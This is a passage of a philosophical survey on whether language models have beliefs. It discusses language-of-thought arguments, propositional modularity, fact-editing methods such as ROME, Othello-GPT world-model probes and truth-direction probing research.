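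Later work fills some of this gap. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In two models with 8 billion weights each, the activations for the cities formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. Given the hint that Sean goes with Perm, the model had to work out that Jose goes with Berlin. When the researchers shifted the hint's activations along the relation direction, the score for the original answer fell and the score for the next relation's answer rose. Shifting the activations in random directions had little effect.

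Such a grid is more like a table than a sentence, with a row for each person and a column for each relation. It keeps the person separate from the relation and lets either vary, so it has some of the features that Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum treat as marks of a sentence-like format. But a table has no obvious place for "Jose does not live in Berlin" or "Jose lives in Berlin or Perm". Dai and colleagues used artificial texts and do not know how far the grid extends to ordinary writing.

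The tags are also less exact than symbols in a computer program. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". The models find an answer partly by its place in the list, but with 20 pairs this worked well only near the beginning and end. In the middle it explained about 20 percent of one model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring pairs. The models also use the word in the question ("pie") and a direct pointer to the answer ("Ann"). An account combining all three methods had 95 percent agreement with the models' predictions. A program that stored the list in numbered slots would find the tenth item as reliably as the first. Human memory for lists is also worse in the middle, so this imprecision does not distinguish models from people.

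A model may also never gather all its information in one place. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), probes of Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the final token could not consistently recover the contents of every box described in a text. This result fits better with the information staying with the words of the text until the model needs it to answer a question than with the model copying everything it has read into a single belief box.

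### A network that learned to use variables

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) chose a task for which a symbol system is the natural solution. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 450,000 programs. Each program had 16 lines, such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", followed by a request for the value of one letter. To find w, the network has to go from w to j, j to k and k to 2, while ignoring lines that lead elsewhere. These chains had up to four steps.

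In the first 800 steps of training, the network learned only that the answer is a number, and was right about 12 percent of the time. It then learned to guess the number in the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56 percent because longer chains often start there. Much later, its accuracy rose sharply again, eventually passing 99.9 percent on unseen programs for chains of every length.

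To see how the network did this, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain, ran the network on the altered program, and copied selected activations into the original run. This changed the answer when the activations came from the lines that the chain passes through, and later steps in the chain corresponded to later layers. One component handled two different steps, so the network had not learned a separate method for each. The researchers also found one group of directions in the activations for numbers and another for the letters' names. Swapping only the number part between two programs changed the answer as predicted 92 percent of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87 percent.

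This is close to the second half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. The network has separate parts for names and values, and its later steps respond to them, although nobody built this in. But the network also kept its earlier shortcut. It still mostly uses that shortcut when the answer is in the first line, and the general method takes over only where the shortcut would fail. It also seems to track only what it needs for the answer, rather than keep a complete record of the program. An engineer writing a symbol system by hand probably wouldn't design it this way.

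Millière and Buckner think it is an open question whether findings of this kind amount to a language of thought. People disagree partly about how much a system must have in common with a classical symbol system to count as implementing one. There is good evidence, at least in controlled tasks, for separable parts that have causal effects, but much weaker evidence for logical operators and unlimited nesting. Wu and colleagues' network also learned a task made of symbols, so we should expect it to be more symbol-like than a network that learns that Paris is the capital of France.

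### Would inner sentences show that belief needs them?

If researchers eventually found all six marks in the states that hold a language model's general knowledge, they would know how that model does what believers do. This would not show that every believer has to do it the same way, just as finding feathers on pigeons does not show that flight requires feathers, since bats fly without them.

The arguments from productivity, systematicity and inference don't show that belief itself requires inner sentences. Each is an inference from what people can do to what probably explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the language of thought hypothesis "an empirical thesis", so it could be true of human beings without being true of every thinker. To show that belief requires inner sentences, one would have to show that no other format could play the same role, or that the word "belief"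 already refers to states in that format.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's approach suggests how the meaning of "belief" could require a sentence-like format. "Water" refers to whatever substance is in our rivers and lakes. Chemists discovered that this is H₂O, so a liquid that only looks and tastes like water is not water. If "belief" similarly refers to whatever inner state psychologists find behind human action, and this turns out to be a sentence-like representation, then belief requires a sentence-like format. Stalnaker's Angus, who consults a mental map, would then not believe that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London, even if he reliably bought the right train ticket. Schwitzgebel would reply, as in Jordan's case, that "belief" is our word for what Angus has in common with everyone else.

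Even if the comparison with water holds, the decisive evidence would come from studies of people. Experiments on a language model could show whether it has the same kind of state, but not whether "belief" means that kind of state. Feng and Steinhardt say their altered model "believes" Alice lives in Bangkok, but add in a footnote that they use the word only for brevity.

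## Whether beliefs must be stored one by one

In Fodor's belief box, each belief is a separate sentence, so one could remove "Jerry loves Paul" and leave the others in place. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that people also treat beliefs as separate items in everyday talk, though not necessarily as sentences, and that some neural networks contain no such items. They concluded that people have no beliefs if human memory works like these networks, but they took no position on whether it does. Anyone who finds it absurd that people have no beliefs can infer instead that human memory works differently, so they expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument.

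If belief requires separately stored items and a language model has none, then the model has no beliefs, regardless of how human memory works.

### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues use the name "propositional modularity" for a cluster of three claims about beliefs.

1. Beliefs have meaning, and we predict people by it. Someone who believes that the train will be late if there is snow, and then hears that there is snow, will typically come to believe that the train will be late.
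2. Beliefs are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
3. Particular beliefs cause particular actions and further beliefs.

Their example of the third claim is Inspector Clouseau. A butler tells him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief is enough to show that the butler is lying. On the everyday view, Clouseau may have used only his belief about the train to reach that conclusion, even though he has long known that the hotel is closed.

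Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, qualifies the second claim. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something, so beliefs rarely come and go alone. We should therefore read discreteness as allowing a belief's obvious consequences to change with it.

Storing beliefs discretely is a much weaker requirement than storing them in a sentence-like format. Separate nodes labelled "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" would meet it, even though they have no grammar. Inner sentences would also be discrete, so a network that did not store beliefs discretely would lack both inner sentences and many simpler kinds of storage.

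### Two small networks

To show what such a failure might look like, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each proposition as 16 digits, the first eight for the animal and the last eight for what it has, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills", until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right outputs for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training.

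If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 weights, and no single weight stores "Dogs have fur". Entering that proposition switches on eight input units, whose signals travel along 36 of the weights, and 28 of those 36 also carry signals for "Dogs have paws". Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition, rather than another, played a causal role in producing an answer.

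Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network, B, in the same way but with a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". The two sets of weights differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra proposition. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, and indefinitely many other networks could too. But they thought all these networks had nothing in common that a connectionist could describe and use in a scientific law. Everyday psychology, by contrast, treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group.

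A dispositionalist can easily answer the last point, since the networks share a way of responding to questions about dogs. Comparing A and B is also a poor test of discreteness. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same 16 propositions could differ just as widely. A better test would be to try adding "Fish have eggs" to Network A without changing its other answers.

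### Changing one fact in shared weights

Egan accepts something like propositional modularity but thinks that Ramsey and colleagues misapply it by assuming that a proposition's representation can have its own effects only if it occupies its own part of the network. Egan points out that they never argue for this, and that a state can be spread over many weights and still be a cause. Egan compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct effect even if biochemists have no use for the complex structure that makes it up. The example fits poorly, because the sickle-cell variant differs from the usual gene at a single letter of DNA.

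Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple network with distributed storage in which one can still add or delete a single representation.

A little arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose a network represents the Eiffel Tower by the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the Louvre by (0.8, −0.6). Four weights turn a landmark's vector into a city's, where Paris is (1, 0) and Rome is (0, 1). These weights put both landmarks in Paris:

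[1.4 0.2 / 0 0]

For the Eiffel Tower, the first row gives (1.4 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 1 and the second gives 0. For the Louvre, the first row gives (1.4 × 0.8) − (0.2 × 0.6) = 1 and the second gives 0.

To move only the Eiffel Tower, we subtract Paris from Rome, which gives (−1, 1), multiply each of these numbers by each of the Eiffel Tower's, and add the result to the weights:

[1.4 0.2 / 0 0] + [−0.6 −0.8 / 0.6 0.8] = [0.8 −0.6 / 0.6 0.8]

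The Eiffel Tower now gives (0, 1), which is Rome, and the Louvre still gives (1, 0), even though all four weights have changed. Setting any one of the new weights to zero would disturb both answers, so every weight helps to store both facts. One fact can therefore change without the other, even when the same weights store both.

As with Smolensky's roles, the result is exact because the two vectors are at right angles. A network with more landmarks than dimensions can't keep them all at right angles, so some edits will also change other beliefs. The two input vectors are discrete, but the weights that store the facts are not. This is compatible with propositional modularity, which requires only that beliefs can change separately, whatever makes that possible.

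### Activation patterns and dispositions

Some critics say Ramsey and colleagues should look for discrete beliefs in activations instead of weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and every other proposition produces a different pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that these patterns don't last. A network has only one pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for a given proposition only while someone is asking about that proposition.

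That rules out activation patterns as lasting beliefs but not as momentary ones. A lasting belief could then be the network's disposition to produce the right pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that such dispositions last but are inseparable, because the same weights are responsible for all of them. But the example of the two landmarks shows that sharing weights doesn't make dispositions inseparable. We changed the network's disposition to place the Eiffel Tower in Paris and kept its disposition to place the Louvre there.

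The Clouseau case raises a better objection. Even if dispositions can change separately, it is unclear what it would mean for the disposition about the train to contribute to an inference while the one about the hotel plays no part. Network A doesn't help answer this, but that may be because of its simple task rather than its distributed storage. It classifies one proposition at a time as true or false and never infers anything from two stored propositions.

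Egan adds that supporters of inner sentences must also appeal to dispositions. A symbolic system doesn't have room to store a sentence for everything it believes, so they usually say that it stores some beliefs and is merely disposed to produce the rest. They have not explained how a belief that isn't stored comes to play a part in an inference.

### Does everyday talk assume separate causes?

The argument by Ramsey and colleagues also depends on their claim about what ordinary people mean. Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, calls the everyday practice of predicting people a craft. People who are good at a craft may have a false theory of why it works. Someone who jumps back from a spilled drink knows how liquids behave, even if they are wrong about what liquids are. If Dennett is right, discovering that memory is distributed might refute a popular theory about belief, but we could go on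 attributing beliefs as successfully as before.

Egan takes everyday explanations more literally. When we say that a woman gave up smoking because she believed it was harming her health, we mean that the belief caused her to stop, but we don't say how. Children attribute beliefs competently by the age of six or seven, and Egan knows of no evidence that they have any view about whether beliefs have separate inner structures. Egan doesn't think behaviour alone is enough for having beliefs, though. A robot that Martians steer by remote control might act exactly like a person, but its actions would not come from beliefs of its own.

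Andy Clark proposed a way to identify the belief behind an action without finding a separate part for it. According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark's proposal is that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects that this test gives the wrong answer about Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so by Clark's test the belief about the train was not a cause.

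We can improve the test in a network. Suppose a language model reads both facts about the butler's story, one about the train and one about the hotel, and concludes that he is lying. A researcher could alter the activations that carry the train fact while keeping the hotel fact's contribution the same as in the original run, so that the hotel fact could not make up for the change. If the conclusion disappeared, and altering the hotel fact in the same way made no difference, then the model used the train fact to reach its conclusion.

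*The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) reviews a later book in which Clark denied that beliefs have to be straightforward causes. Clark instead required that believers be able to judge that they have misapplied a concept, and that they sometimes have conscious experiences involving it. Stich doubted that the family cat could make such a judgment, but said that several members of the family would insist it has beliefs. Stich also thought that philosophers, Stich included, had been too ready to announce what ordinary people think without doing any research.

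Even if research showed that people assume beliefs are stored separately, and that they are wrong, it would not follow that there are no beliefs. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but he was talking about real things, whereas there is no phlogiston. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they had no general rule for telling these cases apart and relied on how deeply the old and new theories seemed to differ. Stich came to think that in such cases there is often no fact about what the old word refers to, so "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false.

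### Tracing a fact through a language model

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might have a discrete code that nobody had noticed, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. Three decades later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for localised facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Their first method, causal tracing, requires three kinds of run, which we can illustrate with the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

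1. Give the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and record all its activations and the probability of "Paris".
2. Run the same prompt again, but add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the activation from the first run. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that activation carried information that the model needed.

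Meng and colleagues then repeated the third step for other tokens and layers. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from feed-forward components, which process each token's vector separately, and much less came from attention, which moves information between tokens. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward components in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's name, and that attention later moves those facts to the end of the prompt.

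### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Causal tracing only changes activations. To test whether the weights in those components store the facts, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one matrix of weights, W, as a memory that returns a value for each key, much like the four weights in the two-landmark example.

1. Find the key, k, for the Eiffel Tower. This is the vector that enters the matrix when the model reads the name, averaged over 50 random openings.
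2. Find a value, v, that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the component's output. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Change the weights so that k now produces v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that normally reach this component. It keeps changes to other facts as small as possible. If the keys are at right angles to each other and have length one, C drops out and the formula becomes the calculation we used to change the stored location of the Eiffel Tower without changing that of the Louvre.

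The blog post *But is it really in Rome?* reports that after an edit of this kind, a model wrote that the Eiffel Tower is "right across from St Peter's Basilica in Rome", so the edit had affected more than the name of the city. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 edits in GPT-2 XL, each of which replaced a true fact with a false one. The new answer became more probable than the old one almost every time, and for 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose correct answer was still the old one, the correct answer was the more probable one 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. When they instead retrained one layer on the new statement, this fell to 40.4 percent. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports that a successor method called MEMIT can edit up to 10,000 facts.

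These results come close to changing one belief alone, which Network A gave little reason to expect. But in one respect the edits are narrower than a change of belief. Meng and colleagues found that they work in only one direction, so reversing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" requires a second edit, which fits the reversal curse. This is because the edit depends on the key, and the model may never produce that vector when a question about Rome's landmarks doesn't contain the words "Eiffel Tower". Other consequences of the edit could fail to appear for the same reason whenever a question leads to the tower without naming it.

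Edits can also have consequences that they shouldn't. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to output that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model then produced text in which Curie collaborated with the surgeon Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, though the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. A person who learned that Curie had worked in medicine would not conclude that he invented the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that edited models produce plausible new claims without any evidence for them.

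### Editing in the wrong place

If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best where that fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gets right. Causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a model, placed many of them outside the layers that researchers normally edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet the editing method ROME had an average score above 96 percent in every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. In layer 6, edits even worked slightly less well on facts that tracing placed there more strongly.

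Meng and colleagues reported that tracing and editing picked out the same middle layers, but they compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues later compared the two methods fact by fact, which is the relevant comparison for discreteness.

One possible explanation is that each layer adds its output to a running vector, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. The model would output "Rome" even though the weights that used to produce "Paris" were intact. So an edit can show that a model's answers can change one at a time without showing that the model stored the old answer as one item. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) takes this problem as its title, and Hase and colleagues' results suggest that a successful edit alone is weak evidence. Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. For example, *Representation Shattering in Transformers*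 (2024) describes a two-layer model in which the first layer had the higher tracing scores, so the researchers edited that layer.

The two accounts from 2026 of where networks store facts would both allow facts to be changed separately, but they differ on whether each fact has its own part of the network. On the simplest version of Beckmann's account, each fact does, and deleting a single weight would remove the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. In Ravfogel and colleagues' network, all the facts about a subject share the same numbers, but one could in principle change a fact by subtracting the vector for one attribute and adding the vector for another.

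### What would show one belief changing alone

A fair test would specify in advance which answers should change and which should not. If an edit gave a model the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model should give that location however the question is worded, and it should list the tower among Rome's landmarks. It should direct a visitor in Paris to Italy to see the tower. Its answers about the Louvre's location and the tower's height should stay the same. Reversing the edit should restore the old answers. Some cases would be unclear, such as whether the tower was still built for a world's fair in Paris, but people who came to believe the tower was in Rome would disagree about those too.

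Even a perfect score would not satisfy someone who thinks, as Fodor does, that each belief is stored as a separate item. They would also want evidence that the edit replaced the old item rather than leaving it in place and overriding it, and that this item was active when, and only when, the model used the fact.

Other theories of belief don't require each belief to be stored separately. A representationalist who allows maps can accept that beliefs change in groups. If Stalnaker's Angus moved Liverpool on his mental map, for example, several of his beliefs would change together. Dispositionalists and interpretationists care whether the network's pattern of behaviour makes sense, however many weights produced it. McCarthy needs separate beliefs only in the observer's simplified theory of the machine, not in the machine itself.

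## Looking for belief-like states inside a network

Representationalists who don't insist on inner sentences still have to find states with the right content and causal role. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which theories of content have largely converged. The state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information to guide its later processing and behaviour. The heat and humidity unit with its output wire cut meets only the first condition.

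A representation must also be capable of error. Suppose a state of a frog's brain occurs when a fly passes and sometimes when a bee does. If the state represented whatever causes it, its content would be "fly or bee" and it could never be mistaken. Philosophers usually avoid this result by appealing to the state's function. If evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, then the state is mistaken when a bee causes it. In a neural network, training plays the role that evolution plays in the frog.

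Researchers can test for information, use and error with a probe and an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the network's activations. Millière and Buckner consider whether a language model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural.

1. Train a probe to predict "singular" or "plural" from the activations at one layer, then try it on new sentences. If it succeeds, the activations carry the information.
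2. Remove this information from the activations and leave the rest. If the model starts writing verbs that don't agree with their subjects, it was using the information.
3. Find a sentence with a singular subject for which the model wrongly chose a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural", and shifting the activations to "singular" corrects the verb, the model had probably misrepresented the subject.

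The last test still relies on a theory of function. Without one, we could say only that one state of the network caused another.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of these methods is on a network that learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, which changes the trapped disc's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was recorded only as a list of moves, without the rules or any information about the board.

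The network's first choice of move was illegal 93 percent of the time before training and 0.01 percent of the time after. Memorising games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe computes:

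p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the vector of activations and W is a table of weights that the probe learns. Multiplying them gives one score for each possible answer. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 percent for an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong, but about 25 percent wrong on an untrained network, so the extra layer alone does not explain their accuracy.

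Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they used the categories "black" and "white". Othello-GPT distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's discs. Linear probes that used "mine" and "yours" instead classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly.

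A linear probe can fail to read a disc's colour even when the activations determine it. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m × t = 1. Suppose the activations carry m and t separately, and some weighted sum am + bt + c is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The sums for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The sums for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. This is a contradiction, so no such weighted sum exists. An observer who describes a network's states in unsuitable terms may therefore miss information they carry.

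*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy for the discovery. An eavesdropper on your Othello game has been calling out legal moves, and you find that they have laid out two kinds of seed in a grid that shows the exact position. You could test whether the eavesdropper relies on the seeds by moving one and listening for the next call. Nanda and colleagues did the equivalent by adding the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the network's activations, then comparing the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Changing a disc's owner this way gave an average of 0.10 errors over 1,000 test cases, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left alone. Li and colleagues had similar success with a more complicated method, even for positions that no legal game could reach.

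Othello-GPT therefore meets the information and use conditions, but the evidence that it meets the error condition is less complete. Training selected the network's states for predicting legal moves, which provides a standard by which an inner board can be wrong. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games chose illegal moves about 5 percent of the time, and the best probes got 9.4 percent of its squares wrong. To show that the illegal moves came from errors in the inner board, researchers would have to correct the board in those cases and see whether the move became legal.

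### A collection of local rules

Othello-GPT seems to use many separate rules for particular board patterns, where a programmer would write one general rule for legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found many units in 2024 that follow explicit rules of this kind. One such rule might be that D3 is legal if it is empty, D4 is yours and D5 is mine. Interventions confirmed that the network relies on some of these units to predict the corresponding moves. The 2025 paper searches for more of them by fitting small decision trees, which predict whether a unit is on from at most four questions about the board.

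According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the network may use thousands of these one-shot rules. Millière and Buckner add that some of the rules conflict, and that the network seems to have no single, consistent procedure for tracking the board. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that, from about the middle of a game, the network often identified the legal moves before the layer where probes could recover the whole board. Late in a game, it may need only the information that a square is empty and a few facts about the square's neighbours. But changing the inner board in late positions still changed the moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors.

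The local rules are evidence that Othello-GPT has not grasped the general principle of a legal move. They are much weaker evidence that it does not represent the board, since many of the rules respond to where the discs are. A person who had learned Othello as a long list of patterns would still have beliefs about the position. But there is no evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to simulate future moves, as a person can.

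### Four standards for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) ask when a state of a language model is like a belief, rather than a representation of grammar or of an Othello board. They look for an internal feature that distinguishes sentences the model takes to be true from those it takes to be false. They propose four standards, each of which can be met by degrees.

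| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | On subjects the model should know about, it mostly marks true sentences as true |
| Coherence | Its marks are roughly consistent, survive rewording, and extend to sentences built with words such as "and" |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the marks works for cities, numbers and other subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the marks as a believer relies on beliefs when it produces its output |

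Accuracy and coherence resemble Davidson's principle of charity. Uniformity is a more practical requirement, because if every subject needed its own method, researchers could not find out what a model believed about questions whose answers they did not know. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track the truth piecemeal and still, in some sense, have beliefs. A person who used a map for places and a list for people would also do badly on uniformity.

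They also accept that many theories of belief don't require inner representations. They look inside language models mainly because they think the behavioural evidence is limited, since models don't plan far ahead and have no use for money from a bet. This argument has weakened since they made it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a task into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. Smolin and Wilder could infer degrees of belief from choices with imaginary payoffs.

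### Truth probes and the word "not"

Early attempts to find belief-like states relied mostly on probe accuracy. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a network's activations for true and false sentences, such as "Penguins can fly", and the probes did well. Herrmann and Levinstein later noticed that the sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

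In 2024, Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation based on two directions they found in the activations. One separates true sentences from false ones, whether or not they are negated. The other also separates them, but true sentences fall on one side if they are affirmative and on the opposite side if they are negated.

| Sentence | True? | General direction | Reversing direction |
|---|---|---|---|
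| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | No | −1 | −1 |
| Lyon is not the capital of France | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained only on the affirmative sentences can succeed with either number. If it uses the general direction, it will also classify the negated sentences correctly, but if it uses the reversing direction, it will get both wrong. If it adds the two numbers, both negated sentences will score zero, so it cannot distinguish them. In this example, the reversing number is positive whenever "Paris" occurs with "the capital of France", so a network could compute it by associating the two phrases and ignoring "not".

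*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the result also depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements of fact classified other statements of the same kind almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, the probes for layers 4 to 10 systematically labelled true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes for the middle layers worked well on the negated statements too. One possible explanation is that the network first represents which things are associated and only takes "not" into account in later layers.

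Reversing the answers of a probe that is always wrong makes it always right. But Herrmann and Levinstein would treat the reversed direction as a different method of reading the activations. A network whose activations had to be read one way for affirmative sentences and the opposite way for negated ones would therefore do badly on uniformity, however much information those activations carried.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether the failures on negation come from the probes. It hypothesizes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe, and describes a test on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Researchers train probes on affirmative statements about six topics and apply them to the negated versions. A probe passes if it scores a random true statement above a random false one more than half the time. This rules out a reversed direction, but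 it is a low standard for reading off what a model believes.

### Why consistency is not enough

Training a probe for accuracy requires sentences that people have already labelled as true or false. In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels by using the fact that a sentence and its negation have opposite truth values. Their probe gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, and training reduces this loss:

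loss = [p(s) + p(not s) − 1]² + [min(p(s), p(not s))]²

The first part is small when the two scores add up to about 1. The second is small when at least one score is close to 0, which discourages the probe from giving every sentence 0.5. For example:

- Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7² + 0.8² = 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13.
- Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0² + 0.1² = 0.01.

If a model were confident of a sentence, we would expect scores like 0.9 for the sentence and 0.1 for its negation. But scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give exactly the same loss, so a probe that consistently scores truths as falsehoods does just as well. Checking the probe against a few known facts would reveal the reversal.

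Other mistakes are harder to exclude. A probe could track what is true in a possible world that differs from ours in having Lyon as the capital of France. It would give "Lyon is the capital of France" a score of 1 and its negation a score of 0, and its loss would be zero for every such pair of sentences. Adding sentences with "and" or "or" would not rule out this probe, because those words work the same way in every possible world. Herrmann and Levinstein give a less fanciful example, in which a probe detects what most Westerners believe.

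An accuracy test rules out the world with Lyon as the capital only because we already know the capital of France. It can't distinguish between two worlds that differ only on an unsettled question. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore want to combine all four standards. If a probe had worked on many subjects where we could check it, that uniformity would give us some reason to trust it on an unsettled question.

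### Does the model use the mark?

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction by comparing the average activations for true and false statements. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true and shifted its activations from "true" towards "false", or the reverse. If the shift systematically makes the answers worse, the model is probably using the direction. Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction could differ between affirmative and negated statements about the same cities, and one of their hypotheses was that models have no unified truth feature. For statements joined by words such as "and", probes worked better at later layers, perhaps because the model has to evaluate the parts first.

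*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that Kenneth Li and others made models more truthful in 2023 by intervening along a truth direction. It also describes a method that Slocum and colleagues developed in 2025 to measure how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. They found that further training can implant facts that behave much like genuine knowledge, but that facts that contradict basic knowledge about the world remain brittle. We might expect this if a model's beliefs support one another, because such a fact would conflict with many of them.

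These results are better evidence that a model uses a state than a successful probe alone, but they test only part of a belief's role. People who want to deceive need true beliefs as much as honest people do, but they use them to say different things. So, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, researchers who change the right state still can't predict the output without knowing what else guides the model. Researchers who edited a model's internal Othello board knew which moves should follow, but no one has a comparable list of what should follow from a language model's beliefs. Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can distinguish believing something from merely accepting it.

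### Representation and action

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether the models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They argue that the models' inner states carry information about the world, that the models use this information, and that the structure of some of these states matches the structure of what they represent.

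Some of their evidence concerns formats unlike sentences. Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from activations in Llama-2 models. These states resemble Angus's mental map of British cities. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences produced by processes with hidden states. If such a process has three hidden states, an ideal observer's credences are three numbers that add to 1, which we can represent as a point in a triangle. The transformers' activations had the geometry that the theory predicted for an ideal observer's credences, even when the possible points formed a fractal. A network can therefore represent a credence in each possibility through the position of a point, without a sentence for any of them.

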